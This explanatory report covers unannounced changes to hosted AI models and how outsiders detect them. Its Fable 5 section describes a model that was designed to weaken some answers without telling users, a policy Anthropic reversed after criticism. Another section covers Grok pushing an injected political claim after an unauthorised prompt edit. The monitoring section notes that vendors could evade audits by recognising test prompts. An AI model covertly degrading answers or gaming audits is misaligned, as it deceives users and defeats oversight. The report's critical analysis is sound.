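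Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever changed Grok bypassed xAI's review process. If that is true, the change was silent even to the vendor. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

Grok's replies followed an instruction about what to bring up, but readers could easily have thought the model had learned the material in training or found it on the web. Because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations, many users noticed at once that something was wrong. An edit that slanted only its answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

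xAI explained the incident within about two days, though not fully. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* points out that the company disclosed neither how the model had been changed nor who had done it. Grok itself produced what it said was the wording of the instruction, but chatbots often make up such details.

xAI promised stricter reviews and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders read it but doesn't stop a company from writing a bad one. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI later had to undo other changes to the prompt.

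### One name, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, people using GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found they were using up their limits unusually fast. On 12 July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI announced that the company was making the model more efficient and temporarily lifting a limit on use in any five-hour period (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Sottiaux described the fixes in more detail in a series of posts, which Latent Space summarises. OpenAI had also been experimenting with the model's reasoning effort, and it reverted some of those experiments. It also cut the amount of text the model could take in at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, because the larger limit had used up customers' allowances. A developer who had fitted 300,000 tokens of code into a session could no longer count on doing so.

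OpenAI was already ending the effort experiment when users learned of it, and it is unclear how long the experiment had lasted. As with the accidental cut to GPT-5.2's Extended setting in January, users could not tell from the model's name how much thinking they were getting. But OpenAI made the experiment's changes on purpose, and it explained them along with several other fixes to a problem customers were already complaining about.

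On 6 August OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol again, but only for paying users in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Work and Codex kept the old version. OpenAI gave the sensible reason that it had optimised the new version for everyday chats. From then on, the name GPT-5.6 Sol covered two versions that behaved differently, which is why this case belongs with the others even though OpenAI had changed the model itself.

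OpenAI plainly stated the difference between the models in ChatGPT and Codex, but near the end of a long announcement. A reader who stopped earlier would have learned that Sol now made fewer mistakes with dates, numbers and sources, and might have expected the same improvement when she asked Codex to write a technical report. She might also have tried out a task in ChatGPT and then handed it to Codex, assuming the same model would do it.

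The announcement's main figure comes from an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, in which answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the new Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. That is useful to someone who had been getting quick answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, but it does not help her compare the new Sol with the July version.

Published test results can be out of date for the same reason. In a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that it continually changes its models. The card's scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. An auditor who copies a score from an old card may be describing a version that few people still use.

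### Claude Fable 5 and the limits users would not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. In one passage, the company said it had limited how well the model would help develop frontier language models, the most advanced ones, and that these limits "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 also restricted some requests about biology and cybersecurity, but users would see when it did so. Willison (2026) and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* both quote the passage at length.

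This differs from the other cases because Anthropic had disclosed the policy but intended to conceal each use of it. People who read the card knew such limits existed, but even they could not tell whether a disappointing answer came from the limits or from the model's own weakness. A researcher might have dropped a good idea because Fable 5 could not make it work, believing she had seen the best the model could do.

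Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is negligible for most customers, but it might not have been for the organisations affected. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average number of requests, the limits would have affected about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more requests than average, which would make the share smaller.

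Anthropic had different reasons for the restriction and for hiding it. Its *System Card* (2026) attributes the restriction to the risk of speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but the terms would not stop the customers most willing to break them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also cited national security in a statement to Fortune. For example, Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

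Anthropic argued that it hid the limits because people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one must be robust, and building a robust one takes time. It said hidden limits could be narrower, so that they would rarely affect harmless requests, and would let it release the model sooner. Willison (2026) quotes this explanation from the statement in which the company gave up the policy.

The critics had different objections. Willison disliked having a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals, and he would have preferred no restriction. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a lab that wants to slow AI self-improvement should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else use it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted that Anthropic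 had legitimate, if partly commercial, reasons for the restriction, but he called hiding it a serious mistake.

Mowshowitz's position seems the strongest. A vendor may refuse a kind of work, and a user who is refused can go elsewhere, but a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer doesn't know that she needs to. Hidden limits also gave anyone working on a related subject reason to doubt even unaffected answers. Anthropic's argument about probing is somewhat persuasive where a single successful request could do great harm. Yet the company had made its safeguards visible for biology and cybersecurity, the areas where it feared the worst misuse.

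Anthropic reversed the decision on 10 June but kept the restriction itself. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and said that from that week Fable 5 would pass such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user each time. Programmers who use the API would get a refusal with a reason. The revised card says that Anthropic put robust and broad detection ahead of precision in order to launch sooner, so more harmless requests may now trigger the safeguard.

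Anthropic also rewrote the system card and noted the revision in a list of changes dated 11 June. Press accounts were not a reliable substitute for the original passage. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Fable 5 would silently switch to a less capable model, which the first version of the card had explicitly ruled out.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What changed | Intended? | Notice to users | Duration |
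|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude serving faults, 2025 | Serving software | No | Status page, about a month after the start | About a month |
| Grok, 14 May 2025 | System prompt | Not by xAI, according to xAI | Within about two days | Unclear |
| ChatGPT safety router, September 2025 | Router | Yes | General notice; model named on request | Open-ended |
| Claude Code, default effort, 2026 | Product setting | Yes | Dialog in the product | 34 days |
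| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | Product software | No | Explained afterwards | 15 days |
| Claude Code, length limits, 2026 | System prompt | Yes, but not the loss of quality | Explained afterwards | 4 days |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Safeguards | Yes | Policy in the system card; none for each request | Days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Reasoning effort | Yes, as an experiment | When OpenAI reverted it | Unclear |
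| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Model version, in Chat only | Yes | Announced the same day | Open-ended |

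## Do people notice when a model changes, and do they judge the change correctly?

People often fail to notice that an AI system has got worse, even when they can see the old and new versions side by side, so they keep trusting it too much. Sometimes they report a decline that nobody can confirm, and if they imagined it, they may give up a tool that still works. When they rightly sense a change, they may still describe it wrongly, which can send the vendor looking for the wrong fault.

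### Missing a change for the worse

*Assessing Policy Updates* tested whether people can tell a good update from a bad one. The 280 online participants coached a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent play, marked the moves they would have made differently, and received an updated agent. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse. Most participants then watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which one to keep.

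One group saw this comparison on the board they had just corrected. When the update had lowered the agent's average score across 18 boards, they picked the better agent only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, and accepted the update the other 58%. Another group saw the comparison on the board where the two agents' scores differed most, and picked the better agent 72.7% of the time.

Testing on the familiar board misled people because an update could raise the score there and lower it elsewhere. A control group got every update automatically, with only a text notice. In that group, 74% of updates improved the score on the board the participant had corrected, but only 65% improved the average score, so at least 9% of updates helped on the familiar board without helping overall. Someone who tests a new chatbot version on a favourite question could be misled in the same way. Participants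 had little sense of the problem, since both groups that made comparisons were about equally satisfied with them.

Users of a hosted model usually have less information, because they cannot run the old version next to the new one and may not know about the update. The experiment did not test whether people notice an unannounced update. Its participants also had a particular reason for optimism, since they believed their own corrections had produced the new agent. The paper cites research by Zhang and colleagues on users who keep trusting a system after a harmful update, but gives no figures from it.

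### How slowly beliefs follow the evidence

Experience with a changed model should eventually correct a user's beliefs about it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's beliefs about an AI change when they see it succeed or fail. Each of the 240 participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated assistant that was right on 30% of the grammar problems, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each problem, participants either answered it themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next problem right.

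The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far new evidence should move a belief. Their version treats a starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier answers:

new belief = (S × starting belief + correct answers seen) ÷ (S + all answers seen)

S is the number of earlier answers that the belief is worth, so a firmer belief has a higher S. To estimate S, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. On average, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under the rule.

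Suppose a user believes that a tool is right 90% of the time. An unannounced update lowers its accuracy to 60%, and it then gets six of her next ten requests right. The table shows what she would believe afterwards:

| Her old belief is worth | Following Bayes' rule | Moving half as far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 earlier answers | 75% | 82.5% |
| 100 earlier answers | 87% | 89% |

The more experienced user ends up further from the truth. Bayes' rule is partly responsible, because this version of it assumes that all the answers came from a tool with constant accuracy. If she knew that the vendor had replaced the model, she could set her old experience aside and estimate 60% from the ten new answers. Even a bare notice that something had changed would help her, provided that she acted on it. (The experiment kept the assistant's accuracy constant within each task, so the example assumes that people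 would adjust at the same rate after an update.)

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, breaks the average down into estimates that changed and estimates that didn't. Participants kept the same estimate 67.3% of the time after seeing the result. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required. The researchers caution that the 95% figure doesn't prove people learn almost perfectly, because it excludes every unchanged estimate. Some participants may also have changed their minds slightly but rounded the change away or not bothered to enter it.

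Participants were more likely to revise an estimate when a result surprised them, so a user who trusts a tool highly should tend to revise hers when she sees it fail. But participants saw the correct answer every time, while the insurer's staff have stopped checking dates and would not see the errors. Beliefs probably lag further behind in ordinary use than they did in this experiment.

Beliefs about the assistant also spread from one task to another. When a participant rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task, she rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, unrelated task. Biswas and colleagues found that these beliefs strongly predicted whether people let the assistant answer. This can mislead people when an update improves one ability and damages another. An employee who finds that the new summariser handles sums well may trust it more with dates, which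 it now handles worse than before.

### Complaints of a decline that nobody could confirm

In late 2023 many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy", writing only part of a program or telling them to do the work themselves. In December OpenAI replied on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the behaviour was not intentional. It promised to look into a fix, and in January 2024 it released a new preview version of GPT-4 that it said would reduce the laziness.

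OpenAI had thus denied updating the model recently, but it had not denied that GPT-4 was leaving work unfinished. Some users may have been noticing a change several weeks after it arrived with the November version. The decline remains unconfirmed without figures on how often GPT-4 left work unfinished before and after that version's release.

OpenAI later investigated similar complaints about Codex. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux (writing as Tibo, 2025) reported that his team had found no conclusive large problem that would explain a steady decline. The team did find several smaller faults, and found that Codex's behaviour had shifted over time, partly because of new features such as compaction, which condenses a long session so that the model can continue working on it. People who said their results had got worse may well have been right, though those who suspected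 a single hidden cause were probably mistaken.

GPT-6 Astra drew complaints within days of its launch on 3 September 2026. 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) quoted Tibo, OpenAI's Codex product lead, as saying on 12 September that the company had found and fixed several defects with help from some affected users. Three days later, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released a new version of its app. Some users said the update eased the problem but didn't end it.

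According to 快科技, many Chinese-speaking users also believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The evidence is a collection of forum posts, so this remains unverified. OpenAI confirmed defects, so the complaints about Astra had some basis, but users may still have been wrong about how widespread the faults were or what caused them.

None of these three episodes is a proven case of people perceiving a change that did not happen. Such a case would be hard to prove, because the vendor would have to show that the weights, prompts, router and serving software had all stayed the same. There are still good reasons to expect false alarms.

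Chance alone would produce complaints that a model has got worse, even if it hadn't changed. Suppose a model handles 80% of requests well, every request is equally hard, and each user sends ten a week. A user will get five or fewer good answers in about 3.3% of weeks, and has an 82% chance of at least one such week in a year. Among a million such users, about 33,000 will have a bad week in any given week. A few hundred posts from these people would look like a wave of complaints, and each person posting would find others online who had noticed the same thing.

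People also tend to give a model harder work as they come to trust it. If a model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, a user whose tasks are 10% hard will see it succeed 91.5% of the time. When half of the user's tasks are hard, the success rate falls to 77.5%, even though the model hasn't changed.

A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, shows how hard it is to rule this out. A programmer complained that GPT-5 in Codex now ignored instructions, lost track of context and often reasoned for only two or three seconds before answering. Someone sensibly asked whether the documentation in the programmer's projects had recently grown, which would have given the model more to process. But users would also have seen shorter reasoning times when OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2's Extended setting. A record of reasoning times on similar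 tasks would have been much better evidence than the programmer's impression of lower quality.

Fading novelty may have a similar effect. When a model is new, people notice its new abilities and share the most striking results. Once those results seem ordinary, its faults stand out more. 快科技 observes that complaints of a decline tend to follow each new model within days, which fits this explanation. But the timing would be the same if a vendor ran short of computing power after a popular launch and cut back, one of the causes the article suggests.

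A vendor therefore cannot learn much from the number of complaints alone. Not all complaints are due to chance, harder tasks or boredom, as the confirmed faults in Claude Code showed. Complaints that describe a specific symptom, such as a model forgetting why it made an edit, are more useful than complaints that the model has become stupid.

### GPT-4o is replaced, restored and retired

The change that caused the largest public protest over an AI model was plainly visible to users. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from most users' menus. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".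 It said this feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), by its retirement the model had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, including 451 as the default.

The remaining group may have been larger than the 0.1% figure suggests. OpenAI did not give the number of people, but if 500 million used ChatGPT on an ordinary day, 0.1% would be half a million. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so if the figure includes them and one user in twenty paid, about 2% of the people who could choose it still did. The figure supports OpenAI's claim that most usage had moved to newer models, but it is little evidence of how much GPT-4o mattered to the people who stayed.

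### What the protesters said

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X, posted from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 13% described a practical dependence on GPT-4o. These users had learned the model's quirks and built prompts and routines around them, and they found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable for the same work. This is the loss we would expect from the box game for someone who knows an old model well.

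About 27% of posts described a personal attachment. Some users had given the model a name and regarded it as an individual who existed only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Others said it had comforted them through anxiety or depression, or wrote about its removal as a death. About 6% expressed both kinds of loss.

Lai also examined why private disappointment became a public protest. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used language about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was highest in posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", where 16 of 31 mentioned rights. Expressions of grief showed no clear pattern of this kind. Lai concludes that many people objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to the new model. That is plausible, but complaining about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to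 choose, so some association would appear whatever people's motives were.

The study by Wu is much larger. It covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify them. Around 23,000 posts gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal, and a post could have two:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
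|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support or a shared working history | 11% |

Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them, and 42% wanted continued access to GPT-4o. About 8% of all classifiable posts were mainly about changes OpenAI had made while GPT-4o was still in service, such as the safety router. OpenAI had confirmed the routing, so complaints about it had a factual basis.

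Both studies describe people who chose to post under a protest hashtag, so neither shows what GPT-4o users in general thought. A few very active accounts may also have written many of the posts, since the average account in Wu's collection posted almost ten times. Wu has so far checked the classification of reasons on only 200 posts, and found moderate agreement between a human and several AI models, but has not yet checked the classification of demands this way. Most importantly, both studies recorded what people said about the two models and did not test whether GPT-5 was colder or less creative.

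### Replika and the shock of an abrupt change

Users had been distressed by changes to a chatbot before. In 2023, the maker of Replika, an AI companion app, abruptly removed erotic role-play. A case study that Lai summarises found that users experienced this as equivalent to their companion's death and accused the company of betraying them. They noticed a real change at once because a whole type of conversation had disappeared.

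*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School study that helps explain why this reaction was so strong. Replika users reported more satisfaction with their companion than with any human relationship except close family, and about 37% called it a partner. A sudden change is likely to hurt people with such a bond even if they fully understand what the company did. Their distress is good evidence that abrupt updates can harm attached users, but it does not show how common such attachment is among users of general chatbots.

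How people respond also depends on what they think has changed. When Soulmate, another companion app, closed, some users thought they could take their companion with them and tried to recreate it on a different service. Others thought it was inseparable from the app and grieved for it. Lai argues that GPT-4o's supporters mostly took the second view, which would explain why they demanded the old model back and seldom discussed moving elsewhere. Only 2.3% of posts in Wu's later, larger collection were mainly about alternatives.

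### Was the new model less empathetic?

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this claim and concluded that users had noticed a real change but misdescribed it. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations in which a user was, for example, grieving, lonely or thinking about suicide. Each had ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. The researchers ran every conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which gave 2,100 responses. An AI judge then scored each response from 1 to 10 on six measures. The three most relevant averages were:

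| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models recognised crises better but were more willing to give advice that should have come from a professional. The gaps were much larger in some individual conversations. When a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm asked for help, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for safe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

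The researchers suggest why people might have perceived a loss of empathy anyway. GPT-4o was less consistent, so it may occasionally have produced an unusually moving reply, and people remember the best moments of an experience better than the average. It also more reliably declined to give risky advice, which users may have taken as a sign of care. Both explanations are guesses because the study had no human participants. The data only weakly support the first explanation. GPT-4o was much less consistent at recognising crises, but its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's and less than o4-mini's.

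The main conclusion is also open to doubt, mainly because the study did not compare the models people were complaining about. ChatGPT users went from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which is larger than GPT-5-mini. Keeman and Keeman chose GPT-5-mini as the minimum a free user would get. Few ChatGPT users would have talked about their feelings with o4-mini, a small reasoning model.

Even the "GPT-4o" in the study may not have been the version people missed. The paper lists the model without a snapshot date. As Wu points out, OpenAI's last dated snapshot of GPT-4o for developers is from November 2024, and it never released one of the later version that ran in ChatGPT. Developers could use that version only through an alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest". Unless the researchers used that alias, they tested an older model than the one OpenAI removed in August 2025.

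The test conditions also made it harder to detect differences in warmth between the models. Every model received a system prompt that told it to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". Using the same prompt made the comparison more even, but the protesters were comparing how the models behaved in ChatGPT, with ChatGPT's own instructions and often with months of shared history. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for a warmer model to score higher.

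The scores come from EmpathyC, a product of the company that the first author founded. The paper discloses this and describes the scoring method, but the researchers had not yet compared the scores with those of human experts. They cite research in which apologetic wording alone could reverse AI judges' safety preferences in up to 98% of cases. An AI judge with that weakness might reward sympathetic phrases in any model's reply and miss differences a person would feel.

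A lack of clear differences in such a test is weak evidence that the models were equally empathetic. In the mental health conversations alone, the newer models scored slightly higher on empathy, and the difference was statistically significant. The study therefore neither supports nor refutes the protesters' claim. OpenAI acknowledged that users preferred GPT-4o's warmth and later adjusted its models' personalities in response. People who said "empathy" may have meant this warmth, in which case they described the change fairly well.

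The results on crises and advice are more informative because the differences were clearer and the protesters would have had trouble noticing them. A user in distress cannot easily judge whether a model has missed a warning sign, and she sees only one model's reply. But these results depend on the same judge and substitute models.

A drop in flattery might explain some of the perceived loss of warmth. A model that agrees less often than GPT-4o did can feel colder even if it pays just as much attention to the user's feelings. None of the six measures scored how readily a model agreed with the user, so the study cannot distinguish a loss of flattery from a loss of warmth.

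## How can an outsider detect that a model has changed?

An outsider can detect many changes by repeatedly sending a service the same prompts and comparing large numbers of replies, often for a few dollars a year. It is much harder to learn from these tests what changed, or whether the change matters for a particular job.

A language model can give two different answers to the same question without having changed, because it picks its words partly by chance. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, doesn't fully remove the randomness. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the chip, the software and which other requests the server is processing at the same time. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 25,000 benchmark questions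 twice without changing anything. Between the two runs, 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. With other chips or serving software, up to 2.8% switched, although the model's overall accuracy barely changed.

Information from the vendor does not reliably show whether a model has changed either. OpenAI's API can return a code called the system fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration behind a reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, using one fixed prompt and six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and even dated snapshots had dozens. An operator who treated every new code as a new model would have concluded that the model was changing constantly. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated, and its newer interface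 does not include it.

### Do two samples come from the same model?

Statisticians call detecting such a change a two-sample problem. Let P be the probabilities of all possible replies when the outsider first tested the service, and Q those probabilities now. The outsider sees only a sample of replies from each, and has to judge whether the samples differ more than they would be likely to if P and Q were equal.

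An outsider can check whether a model has changed by using a permutation test. Suppose a service reports how likely its model is to begin a reply with a certain word. Four readings in March are 59.8%, 60.1%, 60.2% and 60.4%, and four in April are 57.6%, 57.9%, 58.1% and 58.3%. The averages differ by about two percentage points. If nothing had changed, the labels "March" and "April" would be arbitrary, so the outsider can shuffle them and count how often the difference is at least this large. There are 70 ways to divide eight readings into two groups of four, and only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped give such a difference. The p-value, meaning the chance of a difference this large if nothing has changed, is therefore 2 in 70, or about 3%. The test works for any measure of difference.

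Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A monitor that ran a separate test every hour and raised an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 5% would raise about 438 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids this by adding up the evidence from successive tests and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold. Each test uses 800 very short requests. When the researchers deliberately replaced or altered a model, the monitor usually detected the change at the next hourly test. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 tests to detect.

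### Benchmarks, generated text and token probabilities

The most familiar method is to repeat a benchmark and compare the scores, as Chen and colleagues did with ChatGPT in 2023. This is expensive to do often because it requires many questions with known answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project called DailyBench that tested five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days. Benchmark scores also miss many changes, because two versions can get the same share of questions right while writing quite different answers.

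Another method is to compare the text itself, with no need for correct answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had models continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, with about ten replies to each. They then measured how similar the replies were by counting the positions at which two replies had the same token:

distance = (similarity among old replies) + (similarity among new replies) − 2 × (similarity between old and new replies)

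If the average similarity is 0.30 within each group but only 0.25 between the groups, the distance is 0.10. The distance should be close to zero if the model has not changed. A permutation test checks whether it is larger than chance would explain. In simulations, the method typically caught an altered model 77% of the time. The alterations included quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run.

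In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company. All offered Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, so the researchers could compare each endpoint with the original model. Eleven endpoints differed from the original. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the replies. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

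The text method can be weak. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is roughly the false-alarm rate of such a test. Different serving software could also make the same model look like a different one.

The cheapest of these methods uses the probabilities that some services report for each token. Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter, "x", and request one token in reply. The service returns that token and the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average each token's log probability over several requests, measure how far the averages have moved, and run a permutation test. The log probabilities provide much more information than the token alone, because a small change in the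 model can shift them without changing the token returned.

To compare the methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them slightly further, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. The table shows how well each method told altered models from originals, measured by AUC, as well as its cost at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | Sent each hour | Cost per year | AUC |
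|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Generated text | 25 prompts, replies of 50 tokens | $146 | 0.67 |
| Token probabilities | The letter "x", reply of one token | $0.14 | 0.92 |

These costs cover sending each prompt once an hour. The tests in the table used ten replies to each prompt from each version, so the monitor would need about ten hours to collect a full new sample.

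Overall, token probabilities did not score much better than the benchmark, and the margins of error overlap. Their advantage was greatest for very small changes. They reliably revealed when about 0.1% of a model's weights had been deleted, whereas the benchmark did so only when about 6% were gone, and the text method only when about half were. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, returned token probabilities.

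### What hourly checks of 189 endpoints found

Chauvin and colleagues used the token-probability method to check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour. In more than four months of 2025, they collected over 1.7 million replies and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Because they followed some endpoints for longer than others, they also calculated a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

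Nobody told the researchers when a model had changed, so they set a strict rule to avoid false alarms. They compared each day's readings with the next day's and flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference. The log probabilities also had to move by more than 1.0 on average, which means the probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 or more. Their count of changes therefore leaves out most of the small changes that the method could detect in the laboratory, and any gradual ones.

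In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about changes they had seen by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These answers neither confirm nor refute any particular detection, but they show that an outsider who finds a change may not get an explanation.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. The researchers point out that users might expect these models to be especially stable. Publishing the weights fixes what people can download, but a hosting company can still alter its own copy or the software around it. However, most of the endpoints in the study served open-weight models:

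| Providers | Endpoints | Years of tracking, added up | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven that serve open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure | 37 | 11.3 | 3 | 0.3 |

Open-weight services accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, but they would have accounted for about 27 even if changes had been equally common everywhere. They still changed more often, though the difference is smaller than it looks from the raw count. The other services had only three changes, too few for a precise rate. The study did not cover Anthropic's or Google's own services.

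OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. One of them was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 system fingerprints. The two studies cover different months, but the fingerprints may mostly record changes in machines and software that barely affect the replies. The tracking ended in December 2025, too early to show whether GPT-4.1 changed between September 2025 and September 2026, as Facchini suspected.

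Monitors like these can detect only changes that affect the prompts they send and the interface they use. Anthropic's 2026 changes to Claude Code did not affect the Anthropic API, so hourly checks of Opus 4.6 through the API would not have detected them. ChatGPT's safety router would have been unlikely to send the prompt "x" to another model. An instruction to write shorter answers might also leave the first token unchanged.

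Providers can also obstruct monitoring, deliberately or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A provider that recognised the test prompts could keep giving the old replies to those alone. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that a vendor can evade any prompt-based test it has prepared for. As an alternative, they describe running the model on secure hardware that signs each reply with a record of the exact configuration. This would give much stronger evidence but requires the vendor's cooperation.

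### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

In February 2026, some of the same researchers published a method that needs only the text of the replies (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). The method looks for "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come next.

A model gives every possible next token a score. If two tokens' scores differ by d and the temperature is T, the model is e^(d/T) times as likely to pick the higher-scoring token. Suppose two tokens are tied, and then a small update raises one of their scores by 0.01:

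| Temperature | Chance of picking that token before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

At a temperature of 1, an outsider would need an enormous number of replies to notice a small update. At a temperature near zero, a prompt can produce either of two tokens if they are tied for most likely. After the update, it will almost always produce just one of them. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is clearly ahead, the same update has no visible effect. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and fluctuations on the server make them fairly common.

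To find border inputs, the researchers send each of many short prompts three times at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then record 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a baseline. Each later check needs only three replies per prompt. In tests on altered open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90, and hourly monitoring would have cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The closest earlier method that used only text, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67 a year. That version did much better than the one in the 2025 comparison, so the 0.67 there was partly due to the settings.

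The researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. This confirms that the method can detect a real replacement. But since the detected changes can include disclosed ones, neither this count nor the earlier 37 is an exact count of silent updates.

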